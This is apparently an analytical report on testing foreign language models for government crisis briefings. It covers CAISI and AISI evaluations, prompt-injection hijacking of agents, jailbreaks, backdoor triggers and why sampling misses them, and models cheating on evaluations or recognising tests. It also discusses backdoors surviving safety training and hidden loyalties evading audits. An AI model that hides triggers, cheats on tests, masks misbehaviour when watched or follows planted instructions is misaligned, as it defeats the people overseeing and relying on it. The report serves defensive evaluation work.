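All of these calculations require the test cases to come from the same distribution as real use, with each kind of question appearing about as often as staff will ask it. Cases written in peacetime reflect the crises that officers can imagine. If the officers write cases about land borders and then face a naval blockade, the bound no longer applies. Regular retesting with new examples from real use can correct for this if the work changes slowly, but a crisis may change it suddenly.

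### Why the bound fails for a backdoor

A backdoor is designed to break this condition. If its trigger is three tokens in a fixed order, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000³, or 10^15, possible sequences. A machine testing a million per second would need about 32 years to try them all. Long test cases cover many sequences at once, but 3,000 cases with 200,000 tokens of reports each would include at most 600 million three-token sequences, less than one in a million of the total. The real coverage would be even smaller, because ordinary prose repeats phrases.

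An attacker would probably want a trigger that looks natural in a report, which leaves fewer candidates to search, and guided searches can find triggers more efficiently than random ones. The more basic problem is that an adversary chooses when the trigger appears. Suppose it occurs in one ordinary prompt in a billion. The 3,000 clean tests then correctly indicate that the model almost never fails in ordinary use. During the crisis, the adversary puts the phrase into a public statement, which the ministry feeds to the model with that day's reports. The failure rate jumps from nearly zero to nearly one. Adding more test cases from ordinary use would not have warned the ministry, because the attack leaves the average failure rate in ordinary use almost unchanged.

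Acceptance tests are more likely to find a trigger when it is a topic, because the test prompts only have to mention it, as CrowdStrike's did with Tibet. If 300 of the ministry's cases concern one border and the model passes them all, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate for questions about that border, even if such questions are rare in normal work. The staff can repeat this for each subject they consider sensitive. They could still miss a trigger that combines the border with, say, a particular minister's name.

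### Models that cheat on tests

The statistics also assume that a model passes a test by doing the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI researchers Hamin and Edelman looked for exceptions by using an AI tool to review logs of CAISI's past coding and cybersecurity tests. They distinguish solution contamination, in which a model gets information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring.

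On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success achieved by cheating, usually by finding the answer online. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair software, contamination accounted for at least 0.1% and grader gaming for 0.2%. Cheating reached 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where models were supposed to exploit a specific vulnerability but sometimes crashed the server instead. The instructions were partly to blame, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) acknowledges that the Cybench prompt had not told models to avoid looking up solutions. CAISI has since clarified its rules and removed internet access from its coding tests.

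The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models tried to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within stated limits. A second language model read the full record of each run and marked any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. All five models tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the second model may have missed some cases. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often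 it tried to cheat.

One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

Asking the models about their conduct did not reliably expose their cheating, which they described as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases, according to The Decoder. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and an ordinary buyer may see even less.

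These percentages do not apply to the ministry's adviser, because a briefing contains no hidden string to steal and AISI's tasks involved hacking from the start. Cheating also does not show that someone has tampered with a model, and AISI's use of the word does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. But both of Hamin and Edelman's categories could affect the ministry's test. A model that can search the ministry's files might find the experts' answers. If the staff use a checklist or another model to mark the briefings, a briefing might earn points by mentioning all six key reports without explaining how they bear on the decision. In either case the score would overstate the model's competence, so officers should read a good sample of the briefings, including ones that passed, and check which files the model opened.

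### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave well because it recognises from the prompt that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Recognising a test doesn't guarantee good conduct, since AISI's hacking tasks look very much like tests and the models broke the rules anyway. Evaluation awareness would matter most if a model had a hidden objective, because it might suppress the very misbehaviour the ministry is looking for.

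The effect on the 3/n bound is easy to calculate. Suppose a model would fail on a share p of real questions, but recognises a share r of the test cases and always behaves well on those. The testers will then see failures at a rate of p(1 − r), and n clean tests give

p ≤ 3 / (n(1 − r))

If the model recognises 90% of tests, 3,000 clean cases bound its real failure rate at 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises 99%, the bound is 10%, and if it recognises all of them, there is no bound. The ministry doesn't know what share the model recognises. Through an API, it can't inspect the model's internal activity for signs of recognition, and AISI's results are a reason to doubt a model's answers about its own conduct.

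The ministry can make tests harder to distinguish from real work. Invented countries, tidy files and questions with one neat answer could reveal that a request is a test. Real reports, with their duplicates and misspelt place names, are better, and staff could mix test cases into the daily requests. Following the rule in M-25-22 that test data should resemble real data would also help. But real intelligence reports are also what a ministry would least like to send to a supplier's servers. M-25-22 suggests that agencies consider testing proposed systems on government-owned machines, which would let staff use their own reports even if they still saw only the model's answers.

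## What the US government's tests of DeepSeek and later Chinese models covered

An agency considering a Chinese model can start from tests the US government has run. CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese models since September 2025. It had the weights for some of them, so it could have examined far more than an agency limited to an API. How useful the results are to the crisis staff depends on which faults the tests could detect.

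### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST, CAISI's parent institute, the 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

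The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of the thirteen benchmarks that measured performance, most clearly in software engineering and hacking. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that GPT-5 solved 74% of the hacking challenges in Cybench and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40%. The models were much closer in general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, V3.1 scored 89.0% and Opus 4 scored 90.2%.

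The security and political results drew more attention:

- Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that derailed them from the user's task.
- R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique. The American models complied with 8%.
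- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

CAISI attached caveats that the headlines mostly left out. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's statement that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including a model does not mean CAISI endorses it. CAISI also called the results preliminary. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, a trade-press account, adds that the findings apply only to the subjects and set-ups CAISI tested.

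### How a hijacking test works

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it open files, send emails or run programs. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that agents are vulnerable because the model receives its instructions and the data it is working on as a single stretch of text, with no firm boundary between them. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in an ordinary-looking email, file or web page, and the model may carry them out. For the crisis staff, a foreign news page copied into one of the four hundred reports might contain an instruction for any AI system reading it to leave out a certain brigade.

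In each test scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's emails, and one of the emails contains an attack that directs the agent to do something else. If the agent completes the attacker's task, the testers count it as hijacked. CAISI's early experiments used AgentDojo, a public test suite from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. CAISI added more dangerous attacker tasks, including running a program from an untrusted address, sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet.

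The result depends heavily on the quality of the attack. Those experiments tested an American model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the most resistant in AgentDojo's own tests. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks they had not used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated environments.

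Persistence helps the attacker too. Across five attacker's tasks, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% when CAISI allowed 25 attempts. If every attack had had an independent 57% chance each time, at least one success in 25 attempts would have been practically certain:

1 − (1 − 0.57)^25 ≈ 1

Since the rate reached only 80%, the attack must have failed nearly every time in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others. An average can therefore hide how often the attack succeeds for the particular action a buyer fears, which is the figure the buyer most needs.

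The 12-fold difference between DeepSeek and the American models also needs careful reading, because it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. Some of the underlying rates are public. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. According to Daily Security Review, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts in one set of tests, while the leading American model sent none. All of these tests took place in a simulated environment.

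American models are vulnerable as well. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, but some were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on a robust model were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while attacks that worked on weak models did not transfer as readily to robust ones. Choosing a more resistant model therefore reduces the danger considerably but does not remove it.

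The attacker's tasks described by CAISI all end in an action that testers can find in a log, such as an email or a download. A model hijacked while writing a briefing might take no such action. If it left one brigade out of its summary, the log would show only that it read the reports and wrote two pages. The crisis staff would have to build their own version of the test, with attacks that try to change what the briefing includes.

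### Jailbreaks and political narratives

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request to get around the model's refusals. The 94% figure matters to an agency that offers a chatbot to the public or worries about its own staff misusing one. It matters much less to the crisis staff, because an officer who wants an honest summary has no reason to jailbreak the model.

The narrative test is more relevant to advice. CAISI asked the models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. CAISI explains the scoring in its later evaluation of another model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Each question has a list of Party talking points, and a model's score is the average percentage of those points that its answers agree with.

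Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with the Party's misleading talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Ticong also says that CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of using the vendors' APIs. This cannot be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not published. For DeepSeek, it means that no filter on the company's own servers could have altered the answers, so the slant must have come from the weights.

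The State and Commerce Departments were also testing Chinese models, according to a government memo described in Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). They asked the models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions. A State Department official said the government might publish the results to raise awareness of the risks.

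A list of talking points can expose only slants that somebody has already written down. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) instead tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high with open questions based on Chinese-language news articles, with the names, dates and places removed. Both models received the questions in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. A slanted answer to a question that doesn't name a subject such as Taiwan would suggest a more general slant in the model's reasoning. But a program rated the answers, so the results also depend on how well it detects propaganda.

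Neither design tests a model's recommendations. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* comes closer to what the crisis staff need, because it looks for biases in DeepSeek's foreign-policy advice. It recommends that national security organisations keep evaluating their models on realistic scenarios and fine-tune them on data selected by experts.

### How the later evaluations differed

CAISI has not repeated the whole DeepSeek evaluation for each new Chinese model, and the selection of tests has changed from report to report.

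| Model and date of publication | What CAISI tested | How it ran the model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives | From the weights |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Capability, political narratives in four languages | Not stated |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Capability, cost | On rented cloud processors |
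| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, jailbreaks and other safeguards | From downloaded weights, on its own cloud servers |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with the UK) | Hacking capability, safeguards against hacking | Not stated; the hosting set-up limited the tests |

CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, depended on the language of the questions. The model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. (CAISI had enlarged its set of questions, so these scores are not comparable with those from the DeepSeek report.) In Chinese, the model was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. A ministry that tested it only in English would have thought it much more neutral than it is in Chinese. The crisis staff may ask questions in English about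 reports written in Chinese, and CAISI's results don't show which language would matter more in that case, so the staff would have to test the combination they use.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reported only on capability and cost. It combined the benchmark results into one score using item response theory, a method that statisticians first developed for human exams:

P(model i solves task j) = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

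Here θ is a model's capability, δ is a task's difficulty, and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The calculation estimates capability and difficulty together, as in the method Keller and colleagues recommend. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI gave 800 points to V4 Pro and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 solved half the tasks of a certain difficulty, V4 Pro would solve about 7% of them. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. The tasks covered hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and none resembled summarising four hundred reports.

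In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again included security tests. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with published weights at the time. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on each model, using four attacker's tasks and delivering the attacks by email, calendar event or document. For each combination of task and delivery method, it chose the best attack on one set of scenarios and measured that attack's success on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

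CAISI then used an automated red-teaming system, which searches for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist more rounds of this than the other models with published weights, but fewer than the closed American models. This second test deserves more weight, given how much better the custom attacks worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was much narrower, with only one attacker's task and one way of delivering the attack. CAISI was right to conclude only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" to hijacking than other models with published weights.

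GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked for working attacks on software but stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI notes that anyone who runs the model can remove its refusals.

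*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was narrower than the previous report. It appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and shortly before the company planned to publish the weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The evaluators said they ran only a small selection of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". NIST has since published an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026.

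The report on Kimi K2 Thinking includes a test of political narratives, but the reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not. The 2026 reports concentrate on the models' capabilities and how easily others could misuse or hijack them. An agency that wants to know whether GLM-5.2 slants its account of a border dispute will have to run its own test.

### Criticisms of the evaluations

Some criticisms concern which models CAISI chose for comparison. The American models in the DeepSeek evaluation all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk notes that CAISI did not include Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, although Grok has produced misinformation and hateful language. The results therefore support a claim only about those two companies' models, and a different American selection might have narrowed the gap with DeepSeek.

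An agency that insists on holding the weights cannot use GPT-5 or Opus 4, so the relevant American model is gpt-oss. On CAISI's eight capability benchmarks, DeepSeek V3.1 was ahead of gpt-oss on six and behind only on the two hacking tests. Kimi K2 Thinking was ahead on seven. Higher scores do not make the Chinese models safer, but a ministry that wants weights from an American supplier might have to accept a less capable model.

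In the GLM-5.2 tests of security and safeguards, CAISI ran the American models with their suppliers' filters on and GLM-5.2 with no additional filters. CAISI's reason is that this matches what users would get, because someone running GLM-5.2 on their own servers receives no filters with it. The comparison is fair for a buyer who will install the model as it comes, but less informative for an agency that plans to add its own filters.

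The private benchmarks have drawn criticism because outsiders can't repeat the tests. takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian article, reports complaints that two of the nine benchmarks for V4 Pro were private and that the gap was largest on those two. CAISI's figures partly support the second complaint. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 and 34 percentage points on the two private benchmarks, and by no more than 7 on six of the other seven. But the largest gap, 39 points, was on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI describes as public. V4 Pro's score on that set also calls for some caution, because CAISI ran only part of the set and estimated the rest statistically.

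One argument for CAISI's use of closed benchmarks is that developers are less likely to have trained their models on secret questions than on public ones. An independent body, the ARC Prize Foundation, owns one of the two closed benchmarks. CAISI also says it committed to the full set of benchmarks before seeing the results. That would rule out dropping tests on which DeepSeek did well, though CAISI could still have picked a set that it expected to favour American models.

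The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It notes that CAISI reported a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. The two measures use different tests, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that either is biased. But the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, presented the DeepSeek results as proof of American dominance, which gave readers a reason to suspect the tests.

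The later reports are some evidence that CAISI is not simply biased against Chinese models. In 2025 it found that an American model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance. But in 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, and it also reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. An agency that wanted only to discredit Chinese models would probably have left out the 2026 price comparison and the hijacking result. Politics may influence which questions CAISI asks more than the numbers it publishes, and a reader can allow for this by looking at what each test measured.

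### What other assessments examined

Some assessments of Chinese AI never test a model. The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit that advises on cybersecurity, looked mainly at DeepSeek's service. Its paper, *DeepSeek*, mentions the storage of user data in China and what appears to be an intentionally hidden backdoor in DeepSeek's code, with links to servers and companies that the Chinese government controls. Unlike a backdoor in a model's weights, this one could let data leave the service, and a reviewer can find it by reading the code.

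Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence operations, examined the models and the products that other companies build on them. Its *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the Party's "information guidance", a policy of steering public opinion by shaping content. This finding about what the models write is compatible with the American warning about servers, which concerns where the user's data goes.

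### Whether anyone searched for hidden behaviour

The remit of CAISSI (formerly CAISI) includes assessing foreign systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". But its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not describe a search for either. NIST's short announcement of the DeepSeek evaluation does not mention one, though the full report might.

The omission is most striking for GLM-5.2, because CAISI had everything it needed to look inside the model. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API. It chose a compressed version that Z.ai itself appeared to serve, and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that the installation was sound. CAISI warns that tests through the API might have turned out differently, especially for security. It gave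 the model tasks and graded what the model did, but the report describes no examination of the model's internal activity and no fine-tuning to bring out suppressed behaviour. An agency could have obtained the same kind of results by querying the same weights through a server that someone else ran.

The stated scope of CAISI's report is capabilities, security and safeguards, where "security" means resistance to hijacking. Officials may misread a good security result as a sign that the supplier can be trusted. Axios quotes Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, who said that CAISI's DeepSeek results showed Chinese models to be easier to subvert and compared them to "Huawei on steroids". The worry about Huawei was largely that it might secretly work for its government, whereas CAISI's hijacking test measured how easily an outsider can take control.

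Suppose the crisis staff's briefing leaves out a brigade. If someone hijacked the model, one of the reports contained the instruction, and an analyst who suspects this can look for it. Anyone able to get text into the reports could have put it there, even without any contact with the supplier. If the supplier built the model to deceive, the cause is in the weights, and all four hundred reports may be free of malicious text. The attacker might still use a phrase in a report as a trigger, but the phrase would not need to tell the model what to do. CAISI's hijacking attacks do contain instructions, so a model could resist all of them and still respond to a phrase that only its maker knows.

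A supplier with bad intentions would have a reason to make its model hard to hijack, since it would not want a rival service to take control of the model first. GLM-5.2's good result should therefore make the ministry less worried about poisoned documents, but it should barely change how likely the ministry thinks it is that Z.ai, or someone inside the company, hid something in the model. DeepSeek's poor results are not good evidence of bad intent either, because a model that obeys any stranger's email would be of little use in a secret plot. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put less effort into security training.

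CAISI may have searched for backdoors without saying so. NIST lists the intelligence community and the Department of Defense among the bodies it works with on evaluations, and a government that found a backdoor might want to keep it secret. But NIST also says that CAISI's evaluations of capabilities will focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Testers can demonstrate the risk of cyberattacks by letting a model attack a simulated network, but they have no equally direct way to demonstrate the risk of a backdoor whose trigger they don't know.

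## Searching for hidden triggers by questioning the model

Ordinary test cases almost never contain a trigger that an adversary has reserved for a crisis, so the 3/n bound offers little protection against one. An agency with API access can do better by guessing what the trigger might be. Its staff list conditions that an adversary would care about, such as a disputed border, a minister's name or a type of missile. They add each one to a set of tasks and compare the results with those from the same tasks unaltered. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the added words probably caused the difference.

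### CrowdStrike's search of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1, published in November 2025, was a search of this kind. The researchers used 50 programming tasks from ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. In the system prompt, they told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and they added phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". They tried 121 configurations of these phrases and sent each task five times under each configuration, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second language model then scored the security of each answer.

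With no trigger words, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, close to the 16% Lawfare gives for a Western open-source model. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these refusals, R1 planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then answered with a one-line apology. CrowdStrike ran the model without an outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

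The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. One configuration has 50 × 5 = 250 answers. If these were independent, and the baseline also had 250, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance variation) would be

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375

The gap of 8.2 percentage points is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about 3% of comparisons. But with 121 configurations to compare, three or four such gaps would probably appear even if none of the phrases had any effect. To keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5% across the whole study, a gap would have to be at least about 3.5 standard errors to count as evidence of an effect.

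The repeated tasks also affect the calculation, because five answers to the same task are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for related questions can more than triple the standard error. But the same 50 tasks appear with and without a mention of Tibet, so an analyst can compare each task with itself. This removes the variation in difficulty between tasks and usually makes the comparison more precise. Which effect is larger depends on whether mentioning Tibet makes the answers slightly worse on all the tasks or much worse on a few.

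The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post's account of CrowdStrike's tests, reports a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general. If that figure is comparable, the gap for Tibet shrinks to 4.4 points, little more than one standard error. The same account gives 42.1% for a project on behalf of the Islamic State, a much clearer difference. But developers in any country might train a model to avoid helping the Islamic State, so this result is less informative about Chinese political training.

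Pooling the configurations makes the evidence stronger. CrowdStrike's list of phrases appears to combine twelve contexts with nine political or geographical settings, including a blank option in each group, and to add thirteen named organisations, which gives exactly 121 configurations. If so, "based in Tibet" appears in twelve of them, with 3,000 answers in total. A gap of 8.2 points across those twelve would be about 7.6 standard errors, and still about 2.5 if the true standard error were three times as large. The correction for multiple comparisons would also be milder, because only eight settings would be compared with the blank. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it gives no pooled rates for readers to check.

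The scoring model's errors are a smaller worry. It agreed with a human about which code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers. If its mistakes were equally common in both directions and in every configuration, they would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 8.2 but would not create a gap where none existed. They could create a false gap if the scoring model judged code more harshly for mentioning Tibet. Removing such names before scoring would prevent this.

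CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code. But it published its prompt template and its list of phrases, and R1's weights are public, so a sceptic could run a similar test.

CrowdStrike doubts that the insecure code was deliberate. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, which then affected its code. Questioning the model can't distinguish this kind of accident from sabotage, because both could produce the same answers. The difference still matters to the ministry, because a saboteur has a reason to choose a trigger that testers will miss.

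CrowdStrike's search worked because Tibet is an obvious subject to try with a Chinese model, and because a programmer can recognise insecure code. The researchers say that these biases were fairly easy to anticipate. The same search could miss a trigger that nobody would think of, or one that changes only the emphasis of a briefing.

### Triggers made of meanings and combinations

A trigger can be a situation that many different wordings could imply. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied five models that misbehaved when the system prompt implied that nobody would review their answers. One left out clear risks, and another ignored flaws in the user's reasoning. The researchers tried ten techniques for drawing out the behaviour, with 100 answers from each model for each technique, and could not distinguish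 the five models from harmless versions.

None of the ten techniques depended on guessing the condition, so a guided search might still have succeeded. The ministry could easily add this condition to its list. It would give the model the same reports twice, once with a note that an analyst will check every claim and once with a note that the briefing goes straight to the minister.

Rare behaviour can also arise without anyone planting it. Kane and colleagues describe a Qwen model that sometimes outputs claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. Their own test prompts did not elicit these claims, and another team had needed a large automated search to find prompts that did.

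A trigger can also be a combination of conditions. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two at once, such as an American setting and the name of an organisation that would not appear in the developer's own tests. A list of 40 conditions contains 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, but the ministry need not test each pair separately. If each file contains a random half of the conditions, every pair will almost certainly appear in at least one of 40 files. But a file that mentions twenty sensitive subjects looks artificial, and the model might detect that it is a test. The staff would also have to repeat the test many times to notice a small effect.

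Banerjee and Aarne also cite research in which a model learned a trigger by generalising from training data that contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. In such cases, the attacker may not know exactly which prompts will activate the backdoor, and the ministry has even less information for choosing which prompts to test.

### Repairing a model after a failed test

When a search finds a trigger, the supplier may offer to train the fault away, but the backdoor may remain. In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately put backdoors into models and then applied safety training. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that the study showed backdoors can survive this training. The study also showed that adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on failures that testers have provoked,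 can hide a backdoor without removing it. The model may learn to behave well on the testers' prompts while the original trigger still works.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with confessions in *AuditBench*. They built models with hidden behaviours and trained them on conversations in which questioning had made them confess. Afterwards the models confessed much less often but still showed the behaviours. A supplier's report that a model no longer fails the ministry's test is therefore weak evidence that the supplier has fixed it, particularly if the supplier has seen the test. The ministry would need to test the model with new prompts, and might do better to choose another model.

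### Automated auditors

Officers can ask only a limited number of questions, so researchers have begun to use language models as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench measures how well this works. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of these behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The auditor questions a target model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each target with each set of tools.

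The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and 58% using the best tool. In that tool, a helper model writes many fragments of text for the target model to continue outside the chat format, which can reveal what the target learned in training. Some suppliers' APIs accept only chat messages, so an agency may not be able to use this tool. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was about 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

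In one case, models praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed them but behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely noticed this in conversation. When a tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This gave the auditor a possible trigger to test, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

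These success rates probably overstate how well the method would work, at least for a ministry. Every target had a planted behaviour, and the auditor knew there was one to find. An auditor that always has to make ten guesses will also make ten about a model with no hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults arise more diffusely. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

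Lamerton and Roger studied narrower behaviour and got worse results. Their models encouraged users to take extreme action on behalf of one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. Five questioning techniques detected nothing until the auditor knew the politician's name, even when the auditor knew what kind of user activated the behaviour. With the name, the techniques succeeded between 0% and 17% of the time on the main models.

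Each of these figures comes from only 30 answers, so the true rate could be as high as about 10% even where the result was zero. The behaviour was also somewhat fragile. Even an automated auditor with full information about it activated it in only 40% to 50% of conversations, depending on the size of the model.

An auditor who doesn't know the politician could try every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition, but the number of conversations grows quickly. Fifty beneficiaries and fifty conditions would make 2,500 combinations, and twenty conversations for each combination would make 50,000. The auditor would also need an untampered model for comparison. Lamerton and Roger's smallest model gave apparently loyal answers in 70% of these conversations even before anyone had trained it to be loyal, so an auditor without that comparison might have wrongly concluded that it had been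 tampered with.

### Paired crisis briefings

The crisis staff can also use the name swap from the acceptance test to search for triggers that affect advice, if they prepare enough pairs of files. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) did something similar with multiple-choice questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They put real states into 151 invented scenarios and asked eight models what each state should do, running every prompt five times. Answers to the same prompt often varied by chance. In scenarios about escalation, all five runs agreed on only 43% of prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%, so two runs of the same prompt would disagree about 30% of the time or more.

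This noise largely determines how many pairs the ministry needs. Suppose the staff count how often the model recommends reinforcing the border. Let D be the share of pairs in which the model recommends reinforcement for one name but not the other, and let δ be the shift, meaning how much more often it recommends reinforcement with one name than with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the ministry needs about

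n ≈ 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ²

pairs, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. The table takes D as 30%. The last column keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5% when the staff test twenty conditions.

| Shift in how often the model recommends reinforcement | Pairs needed for one condition | Pairs needed for each of twenty conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | about 50 | about 100 |
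| 10 percentage points | about 230 | about 430 |
| 5 percentage points | about 930 | about 1,800 |
| 2 percentage points | about 5,900 | about 11,200 |

Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Catching a model that slanted five answers in a thousand across all its work would take about 94,000 pairs. But if all five concerned one border, testers who guessed that condition might need only a hundred pairs, because the shift in cases about that border could be much larger.

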